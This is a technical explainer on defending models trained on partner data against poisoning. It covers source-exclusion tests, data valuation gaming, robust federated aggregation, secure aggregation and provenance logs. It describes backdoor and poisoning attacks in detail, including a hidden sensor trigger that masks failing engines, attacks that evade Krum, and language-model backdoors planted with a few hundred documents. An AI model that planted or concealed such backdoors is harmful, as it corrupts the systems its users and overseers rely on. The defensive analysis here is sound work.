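Two dishonest sources can still protect each other. In a simulation from the follow-up, source A sent points that moved the model's decision boundary, and source B sent falsely labelled points between the new boundary and the true one. Removing A moved the boundary back, so the model's predictions no longer matched B's labels. Accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, and A therefore passed the test. B can use a similar trick to make an honest source look harmful.

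Baracaldo and colleagues suggest rechecking the remaining sources whenever one fails. This could catch A after B is removed, but in the worst case the number of models to train grows with the square of the number of sources. In their test with handwritten digits, the version without trusted data helped only while less than 25% of the data was poisoned, although they write elsewhere in the paper that it still helps at 25%.

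### How much a difference in accuracy means

Suppose the distributor's own inspectors checked 2,000 shipments, which it now uses as its hold-out set. A model trained with the partner's records gets 91.0% of them right, and a model trained without them gets 91.6%. The standard error of a score is roughly how far it would typically move if the distributor had happened to inspect 2,000 different shipments. For the first score, it is

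√(0.91 × 0.09 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0064

or 0.64 percentage points. The gap of 0.6 points is smaller than that. If the distributor had tested the two models on separate sets of shipments, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.89 points, and the result would say very little about the partner.

However, both models were tested on the same shipments, so the distributor can compare their answers one by one. The gap comes only from shipments where exactly one model was right, and the model trained without the partner's records was right on 12 more of these than the other model. How significant this difference is depends on the total number of such shipments.

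| Only the model with the partner's data was right | Only the model without it was right | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.22 points | 1.2% |
| 44 | 56 | 0.50 points | 27% |
| 94 | 106 | 0.71 points | 44% |

In the first row, the distributor has good reason to investigate. In the last row, the difference could easily be chance, like getting 106 heads in 200 coin tosses. If two models disagree on 10% of shipments, it takes a hold-out set of about 11,000 shipments for a gap of 0.6 points to reach two standard errors.

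In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) use paired comparisons for the same reason when estimating how much data is worth. They point out that noise in two separate estimates can hide a small difference between them.

The paired comparison also identifies the shipments that changed. If most of the 16 contained fish, the distributor could ask how the partner labels spoiled fish. The distributor should also train each model several times with different random seeds, because retraining on identical data can change some answers. If it tests 20 honest partners, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

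### When the accuracy test misleads

This test misses a backdoor if no hold-out shipment contains its trigger. The partner's other records may be useful, so the model could get worse without them. Baracaldo and colleagues mention backdoors as a danger, but their experiments measure only lost accuracy.

Targeted poisoning is nearly as hard to detect. If 5 of the 2,000 hold-out shipments come from the exporter the attacker wants to help, a model that gets all 5 wrong loses at most 0.25 percentage points of accuracy. Separate scores for each exporter would make the damage more visible, but 5 cases are too few to give strong evidence.

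An attacker can also pose as several sources. Suppose one company sends 20% of the training data through ten accounts. When the distributor leaves out one account, the other nine still supply 18% of the data, and the model hardly changes. The distributor should also group records by owner, software supplier and bank account, and test leaving out whole groups. The source register already lists some of these links.

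An honest partner can also fail the test. Suppose the partner delivers to hot southern islands, while the distributor's inspectors checked only northern routes. The partner's records might lower accuracy slightly in the north but raise it much more in the south, where the hold-out set has no shipments. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) shows that the design of the test set can systematically distort the apparent value of data. This can happen even when the test and training data come from the same population, for instance because of noise or too few borderline cases.

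Before rejecting such a partner, the distributor could pay an independent inspector to check a few hundred of its shipments and test both models on those as well. A model that improves on the inspector's cases suggests that the partner's customers are unusual and its data is sound. The partner shouldn't choose the cases, or it could pick the ones that make its data look best.

A partner's conduct over time is also useful evidence. The CFPB ordered Equifax to keep measures that identify suppliers whose data it should remove. These measures include how often a supplier gives illogical answers to disputes and how often people have to dispute the same item again. The distributor could count a partner's failed spot checks and late correction notices in the same way.

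### Weighting sources instead of excluding them

Excluding a partner discards its good rows along with the bad. The distributor could instead keep all the rows and multiply each row's error by a weight during training, using lower weights for doubtful rows.

A data confidence fabric is a system that records how each piece of data was produced, sent and stored, and turns this record into a confidence score that can be used to weight the data in training. In *Towards Trust-based Data Weighting in Machine Learning*, Murphy, Roedig and colleagues (2023) tested whether such scores could improve a model. They placed between 10% and 90% of the training rows in a low-trust group and altered rows within it. They then compared weighting all rows equally, excluding the low-trust rows, and giving the low-trust rows a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 10.

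In the first experiment, a model predicted Californian house prices from location and income. Each low-trust row had a 50% chance of having its latitude moved two degrees north. In the second, a model predicted the jobs of a Portuguese bank's customers, and the low-trust rows had random jobs. Weighting generally gave the best results in both experiments. When the low-trust group was small, excluding it did little or no harm to the results.

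The set-up favoured weighting because Murphy and colleagues knew which rows they had altered and assigned the scores accordingly, whereas a real system would have to guess. In the housing experiment, about half the low-trust rows were correct, so excluding them threw away good data. The bank results are less convincing because accuracy ranged only from about 39% to 41.5%, and chance may explain part of the difference. Neither experiment included an attacker who chose false values to do the most harm.

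Low weights also limit damage less when most rows are doubtful. If low-trust rows have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 10, the low-trust rows have about 1% of the total weight when they make up 10% of the data, but 47% when they make up 90%. Weighting is probably a poor defence against backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test it, but they found that a few hundred poisoned documents could be enough to plant a backdoor, however much clean text surrounded them.

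Confidence scores mostly reflect how data was handled, so Equifax's false credit scores could have received high confidence scores if they came from secure servers over encrypted connections. Weighting data by confidence seems best suited to sources with ordinary, random errors, while suspected sabotage is a reason to exclude the data.

### Paying partners for what their data adds

Data valuation scores each partner's contribution, and the receiver can use the scores to pay partners or to decide whom to exclude. The simplest version measures how much accuracy falls without a partner's records, as the filter does. If two partners supply the same records, removing either partner does not change accuracy, so both appear worthless.

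The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each partner adds over every possible order of joining. If the first of the two identical partners to join adds 2 points of accuracy and the second adds none, each gets a value of 1. The exact calculation requires a model for every combination of partners, which means 1,024 models for 10 partners and more than a million for 20, so operators usually estimate the value.

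Partners who are paid according to the value assigned to their data have a reason to manipulate that value. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example with two providers whose data is useful only in combination. Each has a Shapley value of one half. If the first provider splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs all three parts, each of the three accounts gets a third, so the first provider receives two thirds of the money for the same data. With *k* accounts, it receives *k*/(*k* + 1), or 90% with nine.

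Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also always prevent this kind of gain. They propose grouping similar records and then calculating a value for each group. In tests on artificial data, providers that submitted copies or near-copies under extra names received 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary method and 0.96 times with grouping. Even when the payments are fair, the copies can distort the final model if the operator still trains it on all of them.

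Comparing records doesn't help if a provider splits its data among several accounts without copying anything. The operator then needs evidence about who owns the accounts, or a different way of calculating value. Lee and colleagues call this a "shell company attack" and show that it usually benefits the provider when extra data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. They propose calculating a Shapley value for each record and adding up the values of a provider's records. Splitting the same records among more companies then doesn't change their total value, but copying or inventing records still might.

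*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes how contributors can also misreport their data during valuation. The attack works when contributors hold the data and supply it for each retraining. A receiver that already has the records can retrain on a fixed copy, so it should store that copy before it announces how it will calculate payments. It should also keep the hold-out set secret, or partners could choose records that suit the test.

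If the distributor has only a few partners, it can avoid most of this by paying a fixed fee for records that meet the exchange agreement. A fixed fee gives partners no reason to open extra accounts, but it doesn't reward them for better data.

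## Training with partners whose raw data stays hidden

Some partners can't or won't share their shipment records but will send model updates instead, through horizontal federated learning. The distributor then has no rows to check against a range or filter by source. It has to judge each partner by its update, which is a long list of numbers, and some partners want to hide even that.

### Four ways to combine the updates

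In each round, every partner briefly trains the current model on its own records. The partner's update is the new parameters minus the old ones. The server merges the updates with an aggregation rule and adds the result to the model.

An update contains one number for every parameter, so even a small model's update has tens of thousands of numbers. The rules are easier to follow with one parameter and five partners. Suppose four honest partners send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05, and the fifth sends a false value of 11.

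The mean of the five numbers is 3.04. One partner has almost tripled the result, and it could have produced any other result *t* by sending 5*t* − 4.2. Many federated systems use a weighted mean, in which a partner with twice as many records counts twice as much. The server usually relies on each partner to report its own record count, so an attacker can increase its weight by overstating that count.

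The median is the middle number after sorting, here 1.1. It would still be 1.1 even if the fifth partner had sent 11 million. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes 0.9 and 11, and the remaining values also average 1.1.

The median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead selects one partner's entire update. The server assumes that at most *f* of the *n* updates are false. For each update, it calculates the squared distance to every other update, adds up the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest distances, and then uses the update with the lowest total.

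With five partners and one possible attacker, Krum adds up the squared distances from each value to its two nearest neighbours. The totals are 0.02 for 1.0 and 1.1, 0.05 for 0.9 and 1.2, and about 194 for 11. Krum returns a value with the lowest total, so either 1.0 or 1.1. Its formal guarantee requires at least 2*f* + 3 partners for *f* attackers, or five for one attacker.

### What an attacker gains from honest differences

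These rules work well in the example because the honest partners nearly agree. The median stays between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the fifth partner sends.

Now suppose the partners serve different climates and carry different goods, and the four honest values are −3, 0, 2 and 5, with an average of 1. The fifth partner can set the median to 0 by sending 0, or to 2 by sending 2. Either way it copies an honest partner's value, so no outlier test could single it out. The table shows how far the fifth partner can move each rule's result.

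| Rule | Honest values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | Honest values −3, 0, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | No limit | No limit |
| Median | 1.0 to 1.1 | 0 to 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 to 1.1 | −0.33 to 2.33 |
| Krum | 0.9 to 1.2 | −3 to 5 |

Krum has the widest range of the three robust rules. If the attacker sends a second 5, each 5 has an identical neighbour and a total of 9, compared with 13 each for 0 and 2. Krum therefore returns 5, which is an honest value but very unrepresentative. The attacker needs a rough idea of what the honest partners send, which it can sometimes get by training on its own genuine records.

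Dang and colleagues mention two partial remedies. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it, and bucketing averages updates in random groups. Both bring the honest values closer together before the server applies one of the rules.

### The limit for any aggregation rule

A better rule can't fully solve this problem. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved a limit that applies to every possible training method of this kind.

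Let *n* be the number of participants and *f* the number who may send anything they like. For a model with parameters *θ*, let *Lᵢ*(*θ*) be its average error on honest participant *i*'s data, and let *L*(*θ*) be the average of those errors over all honest participants. The gradient ∇*L*(*θ*) lists how fast the error changes as each parameter changes. The length of a list, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Allouah and colleagues assume that, for every *θ*,

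average over honest *i* of ‖∇*Lᵢ*(*θ*) − ∇*L*(*θ*)‖² ≤ *G*² + *B*²‖∇*L*(*θ*)‖²

*G* limits how much the honest participants disagree at their best compromise, where ∇*L*(*θ*) is zero. *B* limits how fast their disagreement can grow as the overall gradient gets larger.

Let *ε* be the most by which the trained model's honest error can exceed the lowest possible. The theorem covers smooth, bowl-shaped error functions whose curvature is at least *μ*. For these, a method can guarantee *ε* only if

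*f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²)  and  *ε* ≥ (1/8*μ*) × *f*/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*) × *G*²

Once the share of malicious participants reaches the breakdown point, 1/(2 + *B*²), no method can guarantee a bound on the error. If *B* is zero, the breakdown point is one half, as in earlier theory. The next table shows the middle term of the error bound for ten participants.

| *B*² | Breakdown point | 1 malicious | 2 malicious | 3 malicious |
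|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.17 | 1.00 | No guarantee |
| 6 | 12.5% | 0.50 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 8 | 10% | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The proof relies on two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose two of ten partners send updates that pull a parameter strongly towards 100, two pull it strongly towards 0, and six pull it weakly towards 0. If the first two are lying, the right answer is 0. If the second two are lying, the right answer is between 0 and 100. The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them. A trusted hold-out set might help because it is evidence that doesn't come from the partners.

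Allouah and colleagues also analysed a training method whose error matches this limit up to a constant factor, although its proven breakdown point is lower. In one experiment, ten honest participants each held images of a single handwritten digit, and the attackers reversed the sign of their updates. The researchers combined nearest-neighbour mixing with each of four rules: the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and the geometric median. All four combinations failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of all participants, which here meant four or more attackers.

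Food distributors probably differ less than participants who each see only one digit. However, an operator can't easily find its own breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues could only approximate *G* and *B* in their digit experiment, and an operator would also need to know which partners were honest before measuring how much the honest ones differ.

### A backdoor that hides failing engines

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules on sensor data from a NASA simulation in which aircraft engines run until they fail. Four simulated operators had 50 engines each. Two operators' engines had one type of fault, and the others' had two. The shared model estimated how many flight cycles an engine had left and whether it would fail within the next 30.

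One operator was malicious. In 30% of its 30-cycle training samples, it changed the last reading of a temperature sensor at the compressor outlet to 3.5 standard deviations below normal and relabelled the engines as healthy. It then trained normally, so the size of its update did not reveal the attack. An attack succeeded when the same false reading in a sample caused the model to classify an engine close to failure as healthy.

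| Setting | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 operators | 94.9% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| 6 operators | 45.8% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| 4 operators, more varied flight conditions | 99.9% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 16.1% |

These are average success rates over five runs. The median and the trimmed mean are identical with four operators because both average the two middle values. Krum's low figures also suggest that the false reading rarely misleads a model that hasn't learned the backdoor.

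Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the attack. With the mean, the backdoored model's typical error was 16.86 cycles, against 16.59 for one trained without the attack. Mitra and colleagues recommend testing models on inputs that contain triggers as well as on clean data. That is sensible, but a tester would have to guess the trigger, which the researchers already knew.

Krum made the model less accurate. Without an attack, the error was 18.65 cycles because Krum uses only one operator's update in each round. Against cruder attacks, one run in five ended with an error of about 41 cycles after Krum settled on an honest operator whose model fitted the overall data poorly. The example where Krum returned 5 shows the same weakness.

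In a separate test, two of the four operators reversed their updates and multiplied them by ten. The mean, trimmed mean and median all failed, with an error of 84 cycles, while Krum's error averaged 24 cycles. Krum's result owed as much to luck as to its design, because its guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker among four operators, and this test had two.

The researchers also let each operator keep the final layers of its model private, which helps when honest operators have different faults. Plain averaging had brought no benefit over training alone, but private layers recovered about 70% of what the operators would have gained by pooling their data. The private layers didn't protect honest operators from the backdoor, because the operators still shared the poisoned part of the model. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 14% to 100% between runs. Applying Krum to the shared part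 cut the average success rate to 2.8%.

Mitra and colleagues chose the size of the false reading because it worked, and they did not validate the trigger on telemetry from real engines. A real engine might never produce such a reading, and a rate-of-change check might reject it. The attacker would also need a way to falsify the sensor reading on the engine whose fault it wanted to hide.

The trigger was also fixed in advance, and the attacker did not try to evade Krum. The researchers cite a 2026 attack by Foroughi and colleagues that poisons only a few layers of a model and imitates honest updates in the rest. It succeeded up to 97% of the time and evaded both the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum. The engine study is therefore good evidence that averaging is unsafe in a small group, but its 6.4% figure for Krum is probably too low for an attacker determined to evade it.

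### Whether one bad partner in ten is realistic

Federated learning also runs on millions of phones, where the risk looks different. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that researchers had exaggerated this risk by assuming that attackers control 20% to 50% of participants. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, attackers would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. They consider 0.1% realistic for attackers who only falsify data, and 0.01% for those who break into the device and alter updates directly.

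At these rates, attacks on overall accuracy did limited damage in most of the paper's tests, even with the plain mean. On a set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with falsified data and to 82.9% with altered updates. On shopping records, altered updates caused a larger drop, from 85.4% to 76.4%. For a handwriting dataset, the paper reports a loss of 10 percentage points in one place and about 2 in another, so the case for the plain mean is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

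The case for simple defences is stronger. Norm bounding, for example, shrinks any update longer than a set limit to that limit, then averages the updates. With norm bounding, the trimmed mean or a variant of Krum, accuracy mostly fell by less than 1 point even when 1% of participants were malicious. Capping how much data each phone contributes also worked well against falsified data.

Phones are safer partly because the server uses only a few of them in each round. If 0.01% of all phones are malicious and the server picks 50 at random, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. A group of ten distributors lacks this protection because all ten usually take part in every round. One malicious distributor is then always present and makes up 10% of the group.

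Shejwalkar and colleagues found that at 10%, norm bounding no longer stopped falsified data from doing serious harm, although they tested this on simulated phones. They still consider groups of organisations safe, partly because a small share of customers sending false data had no effect in their tests with 50 organisations. They also argue that an attacker is unlikely to break into a bank or hospital and stay there throughout training, because such organisations have contracts and professionally maintained software.

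The second argument is about how often attacks will happen, and the researchers offer no experiment on the effects of an attack. It is also mainly about outsiders, whereas the cold store's owner wouldn't need to break into anything. A contract may deter the owner from cheating, but only if someone could prove it later.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy. They acknowledge that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, even though the same technique barely affects accuracy.

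More recent work doesn't settle the dispute. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) supports the view that earlier tests overestimated the danger because they assumed ideal participation and similar participants. Under more practical conditions, some backdoors still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Others became unstable or noticeably damaged the model, and more poison did not always make an attack stronger. The engine study's results are also mixed. The backdoor's success rate against averaging halved to 46% when the group grew from four operators to six, but that is still far too high for a safety system.

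*PPFPL* (2025) proposes a defence for groups of organisations and assumes that fewer than half of the members are malicious, citing their good reputation. Shejwalkar and colleagues infer from much the same premise that almost none will be. Neither estimate is based on a count of real incidents, and all of these attacks were simulated. A group of ten should probably plan for one malicious member, because being wrong would have serious consequences and the low rates for phones don't apply.

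### Why secure aggregation blocks inspection

Every defence described so far requires the server to see each partner's update. Partners may object, because an update can reveal the records it was computed from. Some federated systems share only prototypes, which summarise how a model represents each class. *PPFPL* cites an attack that recovers private training data even from prototypes.

Secure aggregation hides each partner's update by revealing only the sum of the updates. In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of partners agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum. Suppose three partners have the updates 1.0, 1.2 and 11. The first and second choose 50, the first and third choose 20, and the second and third choose 70. They could then send 71, 21.2 and −79, which add up to 13.2,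 the same total as the original updates.

| Partner | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +50 +20 | 71.0 |
| B | 1.2 | −50 +70 | 21.2 |
| C | 11 | −20 −70 | −79.0 |
| Sum | 13.2 | 0 | 13.2 |

The masks cancel, so the server learns the correct sum and mean. Real protocols use much larger random numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked update reveals nothing by itself. Partners also hold pieces of each other's secrets, so the server can remove the leftover masks if a partner disconnects.

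The server can't tell that C sent 11. It can't sort the values for a median or measure the distances that Krum needs. It also can't safely repeat a round without C to see what changes, because subtracting one sum from the other would reveal C's update.

One compromise is to sum the updates in small groups and take the median of the group averages. Ten distributors could form five pairs, for example. One attacker would spoil one pair in five, so the malicious share of the median's inputs would rise from 10% to 20%. Pairing also weakens privacy, because anyone who knows a pair's sum and one of its updates can work out the other.

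*PPFPL* instead divides the work between two servers, an aggregator and a verifier. It depends on the servers not colluding and on a trusted institution issuing the keys. The distributor should add both servers and the institution to its source register.

### Proofs about updates the server can't see

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden value meets a stated condition without revealing the value. A partner could use one to prove that its masked update has a length of at most 1.5. Several systems combine such proofs with secure aggregation, and they differ mainly in who checks the proofs.

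Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh designed Prio in 2017 to compute statistics from private data. Each participant splits its value into random-looking pieces and sends one piece to each of several servers, along with a proof that the value is within the permitted range. The servers check the proof together and reject the value if the check fails. Individual values stay private as long as at least one server is honest, but the total is guaranteed to be correct only if all the servers are honest.

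RoFL (Lycklama and colleagues, 2023) needs only one server. Each participant commits to its update, much as the partner commits to a response in DECO, and proves that the update stays within set limits. In EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022), the participants also help check one another's updates, and the system leaves invalid ones out of the sum. It can enforce any check that can be written as a formula, provided that fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious. ACORN (Bell and colleagues, 2023) uses proofs that add less overhead than RoFL's. One version can detect cheating but may have to abandon the round, while another can remove the cheaters and finish the round.

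These systems restore some of the checks that secure aggregation prevents. In the five-partner example, a limit of 1.5 would exclude the false 11. But the fifth partner could still send −1.5, which would cut the mean from 1.05 to 0.54. The limit restricts an update's length but not its direction, so an attacker can push the model the wrong way by the maximum permitted amount in every round.

The limit also treats very different changes alike. Changing each of the engine model's 30,018 parameters by 0.01 produces an update of length 1.73, and so does changing a single parameter by 1.73. A strict limit on each parameter would prevent the second change, but it could also block an honest partner whose data requires a large correction.

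A valid proof doesn't show that an update came from real records. In the engine study, the malicious operator followed the training procedure exactly and falsified only its data. Mitra and colleagues expected the resulting update to look normal in size, so it would probably pass a length limit, though they didn't test one. EIFFeL could apply a stricter check, such as comparing each update with one from trusted data, but honest partners with unusual customers might then fail, for the reason Allouah and colleagues' theorem describes.

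### When one partner's columns decide the prediction

In vertical federated learning, partners hold different columns of data about the same shipments. The company with the labels can't take a median of the embeddings it receives, because one describes temperatures and another describes prices.

Suppose the spoilage model adds a score from the cold store to a score from the retailer and predicts spoilage if the total is above 0. Both scores normally lie between −2 and 2. If the cold store sends −5, a normal score from the retailer can't raise the total above −3, so the model won't predict spoilage.

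*ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes "adversarial dominating inputs", which control a joint prediction and leave the other participants with almost no influence. The paper shows that such inputs exist in typical vertical systems and develops two ways to find them. In one, the attacker uses gradients to calculate how to change its input. In the other, a program tries many small changes and keeps those that reduce the other participants' influence. If the group pays partners according to how much they contribute to predictions, the attacker can also take money due to the others.

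Real models rarely just add scores, so an attacker may not need an extreme value like −5. A range check on embeddings would block extreme values, but it might miss a combination of ordinary-looking values that has the same effect.

The company with the labels can test whether one partner's embedding dominates a prediction. It keeps that embedding, replaces the others with embeddings from randomly chosen shipments and reruns the prediction. If the result stays the same in nearly every trial, that partner's embedding alone determines it. Dominance alone doesn't prove an attack, because a shipment that spent two days at 12 °C should count as spoiled whatever its price. It is more suspicious when the partner's input leads the model to classify a shipment as sound although other evidence suggests it is spoiled. The company could also cap each partner's influence during training, but the model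 would then react less strongly when a shipment really had spent two days at 12 °C.

### Pooling records inside an enclave

Partners can also pool their raw records in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Each partner reviews the training program and notes its hash. Before sending any data, it checks an attestation that the enclave is running the program with that hash. It then encrypts its records so that only the enclave can decrypt them.

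Inside the enclave, the program can run most of the checks that federated learning prevents. It can reject impossible temperatures, compare partners row by row and test the model without one partner's data. The program reads the values directly, so nobody has to build a zero-knowledge proof for each check.

The attestation covers only the program, so it doesn't show whether the records are true. If the cold store uploads a false 4.1 °C, the enclave will train on it. The program could require the probe's signature on every reading, which would at least stop the cold store from editing the file.

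People can also no longer inspect suspicious rows. The partners have to agree in advance what the program will do with these rows, and it can safely show a rejected row only to the partner that sent it. Even a count of failed rows can reveal something about a small partner's data. The group should therefore test the checks on invented records before anyone uploads real ones.

The partners also have to trust the hardware and whoever has physical access to it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated WireTap, an attack on Intel's SGX enclaves. They attached a device to a server's memory and recovered the secret key that signs its attestations. With that key, an attacker could produce a valid attestation for a program that never ran inside an enclave. A partner that would profit from a false result should therefore not house the server.

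## Recording where data came from

The checks described so far run when a file or an update arrives. Months later, the distributor may learn that a gateway corrupted its readings throughout March, and it then has to find every table and model that used them. To do this it needs provenance, a record of where data came from and what people and programs did to it. *PROV-DM*, a general data model for provenance from the web standards body W3C, represents everyone who made, changed or passed on the data, and what each of them did.

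Anyone who can edit a spreadsheet of provenance records can also rewrite the history in it. Hashes, signatures and logs make later changes detectable.

### One signature for a million records

A gateway that serves 12 stores with two probes each, all reporting once a minute, collects about a million records a month. Suppose the exact number is 1,048,576. The gateway's software first writes every record in one fixed format, because the same reading written as 4.1 and as 4.10 produces different hashes. It then computes a hash of each record, which is 32 bytes long with the common SHA-256 function.

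Next, the software puts the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It does the same with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, which IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes as a binary tree where each node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. For the four shipments in the first section's table, it looks like this:

| Level | Contents |
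|---|---|
| Root | hash of H₁₂ and H₃₄ |
| Middle | H₁₂ = hash of H₁ and H₂; H₃₄ = hash of H₃ and H₄ |
| Bottom | H₁, H₂, H₃ and H₄, the hashes of the four records |

To prove that shipment 3 belongs to the set, the supplier sends the record, its position, H₄ and H₁₂. The customer hashes the record to get H₃, combines it with H₄ to get H₃₄, combines that with H₁₂ and compares the result with the root. If anyone had changed the shelf price by a cent, the result would not match the root.

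The proof needs one hash per level, and 20 levels are enough for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records. Proving that one record belongs to the gateway's monthly set therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of records would add only one 32-byte hash.

The gateway signs the root together with the dates and the number of records. Signing every record separately would take about 67 MB of signatures at 64 bytes each, and it would protect less. If someone deleted 500 warm readings, the root would change, but the signatures on the remaining records would still be valid.

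The operator can also hash larger units. The next table assumes records of 100 bytes.

| Unit | Size of the stored hashes | What a customer needs to check one record |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 32 bytes | All the records (105 MB) |
| Blocks of 1,024 records | 33 KB | One block (102 KB) and 10 hashes |
| Single records | 34 MB | The record and 20 hashes (740 bytes in all) |

A single hash for the whole batch is enough if the customer always downloads everything. It shows that the batch has changed but not where, so one damaged value can put all the others in doubt. Hashing each record separately suits partners who expect disputes about individual shipments or want to reveal one record without the rest.

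### From readings to a trained model

A root identifies one version of one dataset. To connect that version to a model, each company adds a signed entry to a log whenever it changes the data.

| Entry | Inputs | What happened | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The gateway forwarded the March readings | Readings, root A | Installation contractor |
| 2 | A | The manufacturer averaged them by the hour | Averages, root B | Probe manufacturer |
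| 3 | B and the shipment table, root C | The partner matched averages to shipments | Joined table, root D | Logistics partner |
| 4 | D | The distributor drew a random sample | Training set, root E | Distributor |
| 5 | E | The distributor trained the model | Model file, hash M | Distributor |

In PROV-DM's terms, the datasets and the model are entities, the averaging and matching are activities, and the companies are agents. Each entry should also include the hash of the program that did the work, its settings and any random seed. Entry 5 links the model to its training data, because if anyone replaces either file, the new file won't match the hash in a signed entry.

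*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, an early design of this kind from Microsoft, adapted from a system for authenticating news photographs and videos. Every dataset, piece of software and model in VAMP has a manifest, a signed file that contains the item's hashes and a description. A "transformation manifest" points back to the manifests of whatever the item's creator used to make it. Before training, the developer checks the signatures and recomputes the hashes.

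Neural networks train on small groups of records called minibatches. To check each minibatch as it arrives, a developer needs a hash for it, but usually doesn't know the best minibatch size in advance. VAMP therefore needs a separate set of hashes for each possible size. For 1,048,576 records and sizes of 32, 64, 128 and 256, that makes 61,440 hashes, or about 2 MB. A Merkle tree over single records would make these separate sets unnecessary, because every aligned block of 64 consecutive records, for example, already has its own hash six levels up.

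Stokes and colleagues contrast hashing with statistical detectors, which miss some poisoned data and reject some good data. They write that matching hashes assure the system's integrity. This is true of changes made after signing, but it overstates the protection against poisoning, because the data may already be false when someone signs it.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites VAMP and applies C2PA's standard, designed for photographs and videos, to models. A model's manifest can list its training data as an "ingredient", with an address and a hash. A fine-tuned model lists the original model and the fine-tuning data. Each intermediate version saved during training can list the version before it. C2PA doesn't yet explain how to describe an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, so a distributor that averaged the predictions of three spoilage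 models would have to invent its own format.

One example in the guidance uses a SHA-1 file hash. Researchers showed in 2017 that they could create two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest supplier could have an auditor approve one file and then deliver the other. Operators should use SHA-256, as most of the other examples do.

### Who keeps the log

If the distributor kept all these entries in its own database, signatures would reveal changes by an intruder who didn't have the signing keys, but the distributor could still delete one of its own entries and sign a replacement with an old date. Stokes and colleagues point out that a signature's date comes either from a local clock, which the signer may set wrongly, or from a trusted timestamp service. VAMP therefore also writes each manifest, or its hash, to an append-only ledger, which preserves the order of publication.

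An append-only log is a list whose entries nobody can remove or alter unnoticed. Its operator builds a Merkle tree over the entries and publishes a new root as the list grows. A short proof then shows that today's log contains every entry in yesterday's. Anyone who registers an entry gets a receipt proving that it is in the log. *Certificate Transparency* uses such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

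A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show a different one to each customer. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2024), a draft standard for logs of signed statements, uses the term "non-equivocation" for preventing this. The finished standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026. In a simple system, customers can check for conflicting logs by comparing the roots they have received. Microsoft documents a current service that, much like VAMP's ledger, uses signed statements, an append-only log and receipts.

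| Where the entries go | Whom this protects against | Remaining weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distributor's signed database | Intruders without the keys | The distributor can rewrite its own entries | Storage and signatures |
| The same database, with each day's root emailed to partners | The distributor, once the email has gone out | Partners must keep the roots and compare them | One short message a day |
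| A ledger that the partners run together | Any single partner | Enough partners may collude | Servers at several companies |
| A public blockchain | The distributor and its partners together | Outsiders can see who is active | A fee for each entry |

For ten distributors that know each other, the daily email is probably enough. A shared ledger makes more sense if the partners need automatic enforcement or expect to disagree about who sent what and when.

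### What a blockchain record costs

In *Attestream*, Oda (2026) measured the costs of a blockchain design for companies that sell a continuing stream of data. The supplier registers the hash of each new batch. The supplier and customer both sign a record of every delivery, so neither can deny that the file was delivered. When the customer trains a model on the batch, it registers the model's hash, with links to the delivery and to any earlier version of the model. If the customer passes the model on, it and the recipient sign another record.

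A program on the blockchain stops the next delivery if the customer has not registered a model by an agreed deadline. This mainly protects the supplier, which learns whether anyone uses its data and has fewer unused copies that could leak.

| Record | Gas | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a rollup |
|---|---|---|---|
| New batch | 105,297 | $2.11 | $0.02 |
| Delivery | 213,548 | $4.27 | $0.04 |
| Trained model | 176,768 | $3.54 | $0.04 |
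| Model passed on | 161,473 | $3.23 | $0.03 |
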